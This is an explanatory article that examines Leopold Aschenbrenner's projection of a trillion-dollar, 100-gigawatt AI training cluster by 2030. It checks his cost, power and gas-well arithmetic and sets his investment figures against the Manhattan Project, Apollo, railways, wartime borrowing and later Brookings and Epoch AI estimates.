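# Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster projection and its comparisons with past megaprojects

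## What the chapter projected and how it got its numbers

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* is a chapter of *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. The chapter projects that by about 2030 a single installation for training AI models would cost more than $1 trillion and draw about 100 gigawatts (GW) of power, over a fifth of US electricity production. It also projects that worldwide investment in AI could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. This annual total is easy to confuse with the cost of the single installation.

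Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at nineteen and worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and that OpenAI saw this as leaking sensitive information (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). By the time the essays came out, he was starting an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, from the news site Axios, pointed out that this made him "not a disinterested party". The firm controlled more than $1.5 billion by 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

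The cluster chapter of *Situational Awareness* deals with chips, buildings, power and money. It is the first of four chapters on the challenges along the way, and follows two that argue that AGI is plausible by 2027 and could then speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Aschenbrenner (2024) listed the sources of his numbers as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (SF is San Francisco).

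### Why a model needs a cluster

Training a large model means adjusting billions of internal numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic. Vladimir Nesov's 2025 forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* uses an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Aschenbrenner took as his baseline. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit in most of these discussions, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one H100 at full speed would need more than 600 years. Developers instead link thousands of chips by fast networks and train on all of them at once. Those chips, together with their buildings and power supply, make up a training cluster. Running the finished model for its users, called inference, is a separate job that can be done on other chips in other places.

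Up to GPT-3, in 2020, a developer could train a much bigger model by using more of an existing data center. Aschenbrenner argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the series, that this spare capacity ran out with GPT-4 and that each new model now required an entirely new and much bigger cluster. This let him forecast construction from a trend in computing.

### The projection for a single cluster

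Aschenbrenner counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each of them a tenfold increase, and in H100-equivalents, which put different chips on one scale.

| Year | Computing compared with GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1× | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 megawatts (MW) | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10× (+1 OOM) | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
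| 2026 | 100× (+2 OOMs) | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000× (+3 OOMs) | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 10,000× (+4 OOMs) | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The first row is based on public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the predecessor of Nvidia's H100. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, which gives roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

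Everything below that row follows from one growth rate. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, for a decade and a half. At that rate, it grows tenfold in two years and 10,000-fold in eight. Most of the past growth came from higher spending, and a smaller part came from better chips. Extending the trend therefore assumes that spending keeps multiplying.

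The projected growth rate has held up well at the very top of the market. According to a June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a slower rate, 2.5-fold a year, for the performance of leading systems over a longer period. Over eight years, the slower rate compounds to about 1,500-fold growth, far short of 10,000-fold.

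### From computing to dollars

Aschenbrenner estimated the cost of the GPT-4 cluster in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years costs between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and since chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, with the rest going to networking, buildings, cooling, power and staff, the total is about $500 million. He thought the common estimate of $100 million for training GPT-4 was a mistake because it covers only the rent for the months of the final run. He argued that nobody can rent one of the largest clusters in the world for just three months, and that a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models.

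Multiplying $500 million by 10,000 gives $5 trillion, five times the figure in the table. Aschenbrenner accounted for the difference by assuming that computing gets cheaper. He wrote in his notes that an improvement of about 35% a year in computing per dollar would bring the cost to $1 trillion.

A 35% annual improvement gives Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar figure only if the count starts in 2024. Computing then becomes five times cheaper in about 5.4 years, roughly the time from the essay's publication to the end of the decade. Counting eight full years from 2022 makes computing eleven times cheaper and puts the 2030 cluster at about $450 billion, less than half his figure. Starting in 2024 is defensible, since the $25,000 is the price of an H100 and not of the older chips that trained GPT-4, but he did not spell this out.

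The 35% is also higher than the evidence he cited supports. He read Epoch AI's data as showing that computing per dollar had improved less than tenfold over the previous decade, or under 26% a year, and if anything he expected progress to slow. A later Epoch AI estimate of 39% a year, which Nesov used, supports Aschenbrenner's figure better.

If the largest cluster's computing power grows 3.2-fold a year and each dollar buys 35% more computing each year, the cluster's price rises about 2.3-fold a year. Nesov reached almost the same rate, 2.35-fold, by comparing the systems of 100,000 H100s from 2024, at $4 billion to $5 billion each, with the site at Abilene, Texas, intended for OpenAI in 2026, at $22 billion to $28 billion. At that rate, the largest cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought probably could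 not happen unless AI had crossed enough capability thresholds by then.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in June 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars, and need 9 GW of power. In this projection, the hardware cost of leading systems grows 1.9-fold a year. The $200 billion excludes buildings, but most of the gap comes from small differences in the yearly growth rate. A trillion dollars is therefore near the top of the range of trend-line projections made within a year of his essay.

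### From computing to power

An H100 draws 700 watts. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis estimate that cooling, networking and storage bring the total to about 1,400 watts. Aschenbrenner allowed for some gains in efficiency and used 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row. A hundred million chips at a kilowatt each draw 100 GW. Over a year that is 876 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 21% of US electricity production of about 4,250 TWh.

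The weakest number in the table is the constant one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that computing performance per watt in leading systems has improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because newer chips are more efficient. If that rate continues, the power needed per H100-equivalent will fall from 1,400 watts in 2024 to about 240 watts in 2030, and the cluster will need about 24 GW.

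Aschenbrenner expected further gains in efficiency to be limited. If a breakthrough did come, he thought developers would use just as much power and get more computing out of it. They may well do so, but the extra chips would cost money, and the $1 trillion in the table pays for only 100 million H100-equivalents.

### Checking the cost against the power

In Aschenbrenner's table, the cost of a cluster per gigawatt falls from $50 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2030. The 2022 cluster costs $500 million and draws 10 MW, while the 2030 cluster costs $1 trillion and draws 100 GW. The cost per gigawatt falls because he assumed that a dollar would buy five times as much computing by 2030 but that each unit of computing would need the same amount of power.

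Actual building costs have stayed much closer to the 2022 figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The $14 billion alone is more than the $10 billion per gigawatt that the 2030 row allows for everything, chips included. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia.

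*OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) covered the company's plans in late September 2024, and readers of an online forum compared them with Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. One commenter scaled up from a cluster that cost $4 billion and drew 150 MW, and found that $1 trillion buys about 37 GW, or seven data centers of 5 GW each, well short of 100 GW.

| Basis | Cost per GW | What $1 trillion buys |
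|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2030 row | $10 billion | 100 GW |
| Forum commenter, 2024 | ~$27 billion | ~37 GW |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | ~29 GW |
| Epoch AI (server power only) | $44 billion | ~23 GW |
| Aschenbrenner's 2022 row | $50 billion | 20 GW |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | 17–20 GW |

The commenter still thought 100 GW "seems reasonable for this scenario", because the 37 GW covers only one training system, while other data centers will handle inference and several companies are in the race. That is a fair guess about the industry's total demand, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's claim. His 100 GW is for one cluster, and he counted inference and rival companies in addition to it.

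The forum commenter estimated that, with more efficient chips, a 35 GW system could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. A trillion dollars is therefore reasonably consistent with a 10,000-fold increase in computing, but the projected power comes out too high, by a factor of about three on the commenter's figures and four or five on some of the later ones.

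### The projection for all AI investment

Aschenbrenner's second table covers spending by every company and country on computing for AI, inference included.

| Year | Annual investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
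| 2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| 2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. The power column compares worldwide demand with American production only to give a sense of scale, since not all of these chips would run in the United States.

Aschenbrenner started his 2024 estimate with Nvidia's data center sales, which were heading for $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. Other firms also sell AI chips, and close to half of data center spending goes on things other than chips, so he put total investment at $100 billion to $200 billion. He then assumed that investment would double every year. He called this a best guess, and unlike the first table, it isn't supported by a long trend. Strict doubling from $150 billion would give $600 billion in 2026 and $9.6 trillion in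 2030, but he rounded down a little. The $1 trillion for 2027 is the midpoint of two doublings, from $500 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2028.

Aschenbrenner cited two outside figures that he thought supported his projection. The chipmaker AMD had forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which he converted into more than $700 billion of total spending. He remarked that AMD surely believed in AGI much less than he did, but AMD sells AI chips and so has its own reasons to forecast a large market. The second figure came from reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chips and data centers.

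The largest cluster's computing power grows faster than total spending here, so it takes a growing share of the world's chip supply. In 2024 it has 100,000 of the 5 to 10 million chips shipped that year, or 1% to 2%, and by 2028 its share is a tenth. Aschenbrenner projected this increase because he expected the field to shrink to a few leading labs. The power column assumes a constant one kilowatt per chip, as the first table does, and its later rows are probably too high for the same reason.

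Aschenbrenner based his totals on trend lines. He also supported them by arguing that AI revenue would pay for the buildout and that economies had invested on this scale before, including in railways and in wartime.

### How firmly he held the numbers

Aschenbrenner labeled both tables "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations". He thought it well within the margin of error that $1 trillion would buy half an order of magnitude more computing than he had estimated. The dates were also approximate. His table puts the 100-fold cluster in 2026, but in *From GPT-4 to AGI* he called it very likely by the end of 2027, and the 1,000-fold cluster only plausible by then.

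Aschenbrenner was more confident that total investment would reach $1 trillion by 2027 than he was about the trillion-dollar cluster. On the day the essays came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, asked him how anyone could build at such a scale. He replied that the investment was "very much on track", whereas the cluster "will take a bit more acceleration".

Aschenbrenner cited four signs that the buildout had begun: Meta's purchase of 350,000 H100s, Amazon's purchase of a 1 GW data center campus beside a nuclear plant, a rumored 1 GW cluster in Kuwait, and press reports of a $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning for 2028. The last two are weaker evidence because they were rumors. The first two were purchases, but Meta had only about 45,000 of its H100s in its largest training clusters, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

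His AGI forecast didn't depend on the trillion-dollar cluster in the last row either. He thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar one would be used for superintelligence, or for AGI if that proved harder than expected. He told Patel that his best guess for AGI was a 10 GW cluster, which he priced at a couple of hundred billion dollars, about double the $100 billion figure.

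Aschenbrenner's most important caveat to the idea of a single cluster is in another footnote. He wrote that how far developers could distribute training was a key uncertainty, and that finding the power would be a lot easier across 100 locations than in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* rejects the field's conventional view that a large training run needs one contiguous site. It describes how a company might put smaller data centers near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and run them together as one cluster.

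## The comparison with Manhattan, Apollo, railways and war

Aschenbrenner conceded that $1 trillion a year of AI investment by 2027 "seems outrageous". His answer was a list of earlier cases in which countries had invested or borrowed on a large scale. Situational Awareness gives these figures:

- The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon, each reached 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their peak years. The same share today would be about $100 billion a year.
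- Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion, in today's dollars, in internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.
- Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 added up to about 40% of Britain's GDP at the time. The same fraction of US GDP would be about $11 trillion over a decade.
- Spending on the green transition runs to "many trillions".
- China has put more than 40% of its GDP into investment for two decades. For the United States, that would mean $11 trillion every year.
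- In the First World War, Britain, France and Germany borrowed over 100% of their GDPs and the United States over 20%. In the Second, Britain and Japan borrowed over 100% and the United States over 60%, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today.

Aschenbrenner estimated that $1 trillion was about 3% of US GDP. He concluded that investment on that scale would be dramatic and among the largest buildouts ever, but "would not be unprecedented".

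### The precedents on one yearly basis

British railway investment totaled 40% of GDP over ten years, while China invests 40% of its GDP every year. The 0.4% for Apollo is for its most expensive year. Converting every figure to a yearly share of GDP makes the cases easier to compare.

| Case | Share of GDP per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% at peak, ~0.2% on average | five years |
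| Apollo program | 0.4% at peak, ~0.2% on average | fourteen years |
| Telecoms, 1996–2001 | ~1% | $1 trillion over six years, against GDP at the time |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | ~4% | 40% over ten years |
| US borrowing, First World War | ~10% | 20% over two years |
| US borrowing, Second World War | ~15% | 60% over four years |
| China, all investment | over 40% | yearly rate |
| AI in 2027 ($1 trillion) | 3–4% | worldwide spending against US GDP |
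| AI in 2028 ($2 trillion) | 6–7% | same |
| AI in 2030 ($8 trillion) | 21–29% | same |

The higher AI figures use the 2024 US GDP of $28 trillion that Aschenbrenner's conversions imply. The lower figures assume that GDP grows 5% a year after 2024, without adjusting for inflation. The green transition is missing because he gave neither a total nor a period for it.

The British railways are the closest match. Private investors paid for them, the money went into one industry, and spending averaged 4% of GDP a year, compared with the 3% AI would take in 2027. The same share of the US economy would be $1.1 trillion a year, close to the sum Aschenbrenner projected for AI. Most of the other cases either fall well short of 3% or are based on a different measure.

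### Manhattan and Apollo

Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.4% of GDP agrees with the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 report for members of Congress. Other published shares for Apollo differ mainly in what they include. In its peak year, fiscal 1966, NASA received $4.5 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP, of which $3.0 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, went to Apollo. NASA has also given two figures for the whole Apollo program, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service thought they differed probably because some analysts include the early studies and the later flights that reused Apollo spacecraft.

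The report dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946 and puts it at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. Those percentages imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, which fits 1945, the last year of the war, much better than 1946.

Whichever year is right, spending $1 trillion a year on AI would take about eight times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. Aschenbrenner called the two programs "surprisingly small". They are the most famous items on his list, but they give the least support to his argument about size.

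The US government paid for the bomb and the Moon landings and was the only user of the results, so neither program had to make money. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times its original estimate, and congressional leaders effectively gave it unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it. The Congressional Research Service warned that such differences from commercial projects limit the value of both programs as models for energy technology, which has to sell. The same warning applies to AI as long as companies are paying for it. Aschenbrenner thought national security might lead to a government project, and in that case the Manhattan Project is a better guide, though it was small compared with the cluster he projected.

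### Borrowing, national investment and worldwide spending

Governments borrowed in wartime to pay soldiers and buy ammunition and fuel, as well as to build factories, so war borrowing isn't the same as investment. The borrowing figures also leave out spending funded by taxes. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tunguz, puts the Second World War at 37.8% of US GDP in 1944, more than twice the yearly average for borrowing in the table. These numbers show how much a state can raise when it can tax, ration and conscript, but they are poor evidence of how much private lenders would lend to a handful of companies.

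China's 40% covers all investment, including housing, roads, factories and power stations. The comparable American figure would be all US investment, of which AI is one part. A country's total investment can be very high without any single industry taking a tenth of its GDP.

The 3% for AI is also mismatched, since it divides worldwide spending by American GDP. Against world GDP, $1 trillion is less than 1%. But Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reported a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that the United States would account for more than 80% of the world's AI spending in 2026. At that share, the American part of $1 trillion in 2027 would be about $800 billion, or roughly 2.5% of US GDP. This correction helps Aschenbrenner's case, because the burden on the American economy would be a little lighter than he said.

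Imports further reduce the burden on the US economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman ran the data center buildout through the large economic model that the Federal Reserve uses. He found that the buildout by itself had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imported goods. The buildout's cost as a share of GDP therefore doesn't measure how much American labor and material it uses.

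### How far the list supports the later years

The precedents on the list support the 2027 figure much better than the figures for 2028 and 2030. The $2 trillion for 2028 would be 6% to 7% of US GDP, well above the British railways' average and about level with the 6.0% that Tunguz gives for American railroads in their highest year. By 2030, AI investment would be about a quarter of US GDP. On the list, only the world wars and the total investment of a fast-growing country come near that share.

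In a footnote to his conclusion, Aschenbrenner wrote that $10 trillion or more a year would start to be plausible if AGI led to substantially faster economic growth. For that case, he proposed a comparison with the investment rates of countries during high-growth periods, which is why China is on his list. He did not argue that railways made such a sum normal. The $8 trillion in his table is close to the footnote's figure and depends on much the same assumption about growth. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by then, or that it will speed up growth so quickly, has no historical reason to accept the 2030 total.

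He also wrote, directly after the list, that a trillion-dollar cluster by the end of the decade "seems on the table". At the 2027 level of spending, that one cluster would use a year of the world's AI investment. By these precedents, the cluster would be affordable only if total spending kept rising well past the level he used them to defend.

### The Brookings estimate

The fullest comparison with earlier American booms is in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper that Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, wrote for a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026. The paper begins with the cost of a 200 MW campus for AI training: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per GW.

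He then estimated how much capacity the United States would build. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), his model has 183 GW entering operation from 2025 through 2032 and another 117 GW after that. Developers never complete a further 227 GW, more than 40% of the capacity in the model. At $41 billion per GW, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. Rising costs and early spending on the projects that finish after 2032 raise the total to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

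That is a larger share than any earlier American infrastructure boom in his comparison. Van Nieuwerburgh went through the list in Brookings' podcast interview *The $10 trillion question* (2026), and 许超 reproduced the conversation in Chinese for a financial news site in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. A comparison with Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft shows that the shares are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

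| US boom | Yearly average, March draft | Yearly average, September–October | Single high year (Tunguz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% | – |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 6.0% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Telecoms and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% | – |
| Canals | – | 0.66% | – |

In about six months, the estimate for electrification fell by half and the one for highways by almost a third. AI ranks first in both versions, but its lead over the railroads grew from about a sixth to about three fifths. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that the historical estimates don't all use the same basis and that he wasn't aiming for false precision. He also pointed out that railroad investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years. The AI figure is also an average, but of forecast spending,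 most of which has yet to happen.

His result doesn't depend much on how fast the economy grows. The share would be about 3.5% if nominal GDP grew 5% a year, and still about 3% with real growth of 4%, which would require AI to boost productivity strongly.

The definition of railroad investment makes a bigger difference. The railroad figure excludes locomotives and rolling stock, as EconoTimes also noted, whereas computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the AI figure. Without that equipment, AI's buildings and power infrastructure come to about 1.2% of GDP a year, around half the railroads' 2.2%. A better way to make the figures comparable would be to add locomotives and rolling stock to the railroad figure, which would narrow AI's lead by an unknown amount.

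The Brookings estimate, based on construction projects and building costs, averages $1.3 trillion a year for the United States alone. That makes Aschenbrenner's projection of $1 trillion worldwide in 2027 look reasonable. But the estimate also weakens his claim that such spending is "not unprecedented", since 3% of GDP would exceed the long-run average of every American boom in the table. In peacetime infrastructure, only the British railways and a few peak railroad years match that share. The $8 trillion he projected for 2030 alone is more than three quarters of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend in eight years.

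### Chips and track

A railway line can carry trains for generations if its owner maintains it. AI chips lose value much faster, because better ones keep arriving. At the 35% yearly improvement in computing per dollar that Aschenbrenner assumed, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much computing after five years. Van Nieuwerburgh made a related point about loans secured by chips. These deals are modeled on aircraft leasing, but AI hardware has a shorter economic life than an aircraft and a higher risk of becoming obsolete.

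Two investment booms with the same share of GDP can leave very different amounts of lasting infrastructure after a decade, depending on how often their assets need replacing. Equipping 183 GW of data centers costs about $5 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices for 2025. If computing equipment lasts five years, keeping that capacity running would take about $1 trillion a year in replacements, before adding any new data centers. Railways also had to replace rails and locomotives, but most of their capital needed replacing far less often than every five years.

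The objection is weaker for the buildings and power connections, which last longer. Outside lenders have mostly financed those, while the big technology companies have tended to buy the chips with their own money. But the buildings can become outdated too. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well over 100, which many older data centers can't supply or cool without extensive rebuilding.

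The lenders to Meta's Hyperion data center wanted twenty years of steady income, as they might get from a railway or a toll road, but Meta didn't want to commit for that long. Investors lent $27 billion against a project worth about $30 billion, in bonds that run until 2049. Meta, the only tenant, signed five successive four-year leases and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference.

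### Investors who lost money

The railway and telecoms booms are also awkward precedents because both led to notable bubbles and busts, as Schneider (2026) pointed out in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, a Reuters report on the Brookings paper. Van Nieuwerburgh saw the same ingredients in AI: a huge buildout, untested revenue and complicated financing. He calculated that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. He put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year, which would have to grow by roughly 80% every year to reach $3.7 trillion by 2032.

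In *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, Brown (2026) puts the expected return at 10% and the required revenue at roughly 9% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters he expected the usual real estate cycle. "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," he said, and then prices would collapse.

He was more cautious about how much damage this would do. In the paper, he wrote that strong demand and better models could still produce stable cash flows, and he didn't call the boom a bubble. By his preliminary count, investors and banks had lent about $1.4 trillion through these financing structures, with banks holding about half. He said nobody could yet tell whether a bust would resemble 2001, when internet shares crashed but the banks survived, or 2008, when the banks themselves were in trouble. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which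 serves central banks, rates the risks to financial stability as moderate and adds that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

A good reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf is that he used the railways to show that investors can raise such sums, not that they will earn the money back. Railway shareholders who lost their savings had still paid for the track. He argued for profits separately, with a forecast of AI revenue, and companies only need to expect a return to start building.

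The reply works for a single year such as 2027, but it gets weaker with every year after that. Aschenbrenner himself says investment will keep soaring "if the returns on the last GPU order keep materializing" (GPUs are the chips Nvidia sells for AI). Investors therefore have to see enough return from each round of spending to fund a larger one. If they suffered losses like those of the railway and telecoms investors after the world had spent $1 trillion in 2027, the forecast for that year would still be correct. But such losses in 2028 would probably prevent the two further doublings that take his projection from $2 trillion to $8 trillion.

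## Whether the power and chips can be supplied

Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that the largest training clusters were already limited less by money in 2024 than by shortages of power, land, permits and builders. He said "Where do I find 10GW?" was a favorite topic of conversation in San Francisco.

### Why he ranked power above chips

Aschenbrenner expected the wait for a site and its electricity to be much longer than the wait for chips, which might be a year. The United States had little spare generating capacity, long-term contracts committed much of what existed, and a new nuclear plant of about a gigawatt took a decade to build. Electricity generation had grown barely 5% in ten years, and utilities had recently raised their growth forecast for the next five years from 2.6% to 4.7%. The 100 GW cluster alone would need about a fifth of current US generation.

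Chip supply had more room to grow than power supply, because AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production, while smartphones used close to half. TSMC could make many more AI chips without a new factory by switching production from phones, but each would add much more load to the grid than a phone chip does. A phone's processor is idle most of the day and runs on a small battery, while a data center's chips run near full power around the clock.

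### The natural gas calculation

Aschenbrenner proposed meeting the power demand with American natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He calculated that this gas could run just under 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet a day. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs, the number then working in the Marcellus, could drill them in ten months. The region had about 80 rigs in 2019, so he thought it could easily add another 40.

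Aschenbrenner's figure of 1,200 wells is too low by his own numbers. One of his footnotes gives 0.13 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per cubic foot of gas. Running 100 GW for a day takes 2.4 billion kWh, which would require about 18 billion cubic feet of gas and about 1,800 wells. For 1,200 wells to be enough, each cubic foot would have to yield 0.2 kWh. That is about two thirds of the heat energy in the gas, more than even the best power plants convert to electricity.

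| Basis in his chapter | kWh per cubic foot | Gas for 100 GW, per day | New wells | Drilling time with 40 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His count of wells | 0.20 | 12 billion cubic feet | 1,200 | 10 months |
| His combined-cycle figure | 0.17 | 14 billion | ~1,400 | 12 months |
| His stated conversion | 0.13 | 18 billion | ~1,800 | 15 months |
| His figure for ordinary generators | 0.10 | 24 billion | ~2,400 | 20 months |

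He also underestimated the drilling needed to maintain the gas supply. He wrote that each well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its life, so a single rig drilling two new wells a month could replace the depleted ones. But the cluster would burn 18 billion cubic feet a day, nearly a well's lifetime output. Keeping up would take about 28 new wells a month, or nine to ten rigs. His figure of two wells a month is roughly right for a 10 GW cluster.

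Neither mistake weakens his argument much, and the fuel supply is still the strongest part of his case on power. Forty rigs could still drill the wells in 15 months, and 18 billion cubic feet is about a quarter of the shale gas the United States produced each day in 2020. American gas production had also more than doubled in a decade.

### The wait for turbines

Aschenbrenner expected the turbines to be harder to get than the gas but still called getting them "doable". Gas plants seemed to cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW would cost about $100 billion. A combined-cycle plant took about two years to build.

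Buyers now wait longer than that for the turbine alone. Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August 2026 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 as of July (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Mitsubishi also has a long backlog and plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). GE Vernova (2026) has published the most detailed production targets of the three.

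| Manufacturer | Backlog, mid-2026 | Delivery | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | Reserving for 2031 | 20 GW a year in 2026, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW | Three years or more | Expanding its factories |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large models only | – | Doubling capacity |

If GE Vernova's output grows steadily between its targets, the company will deliver about 100 GW of turbines from 2027 through 2030. Customers had ordered or reserved more than that by mid-2026.

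A cluster with its own power plants would also need spare capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2026 that a data center running on its own gas plants needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. For 100 GW, that means 130 to 170 GW of plants. Combined-cycle plants get about a third of their power from steam, so they need fewer gas turbines for the same output, but the spare capacity would roughly cancel out that saving. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centers worldwide by 2030.

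New gas plants therefore can't realistically supply a 100 GW cluster by 2030 unless its builder takes over turbines that other customers have reserved. The efficiency trend implies that a 24 GW cluster could provide the same computing power. With spare capacity, that cluster would need 31 to 41 GW of gas plants, or about two years of GE Vernova's current output. A newcomer would find it very hard to buy that many turbines, but a buyer that already has reservations might manage it.

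The $100 billion figure is also out of date because gas turbine prices have risen, which Ehsan (2026) attributed to demand from AI in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*. But the delay matters more than the price, as Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, explained in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). Chips make up most of a data center's cost and lose their value in about three years, so every month without power wastes far more money than a cheaper turbine would save.

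Solar power avoids the queue for turbines but takes a lot of land. Patel and Dean estimated that a 1 GW data center running only on solar power would need 4 to 7 GW of panels on about 20,000 acres, plus batteries. At that rate, a 100 GW cluster would need 2 million acres. Austin Vernon, who had helped Aschenbrenner with his gas estimates, pointed out that fixed panels could fit into about 6,000 acres per gigawatt. Aschenbrenner thought solar and batteries weren't "a totally crazy alternative" but looked harder than gas.

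Aschenbrenner blamed regulation and climate commitments for the difficulty of building in America, and called the barriers "entirely self-made". That fits the delays in getting permits and grid connections, but not the turbine shortage, since changing the permitting rules wouldn't increase the number of turbines GE Vernova can build.

### Whether suppliers will build more factories

Patel and Dean thought the makers of turbines, transformers and other equipment might be slow to expand. At normal profit margins, a new factory is worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years, and these cautious companies don't share Aschenbrenner's expectations about AGI. They also remember the early 2000s, when GE, Siemens and others expanded massively to meet a surge in electricity demand that never came, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted them.

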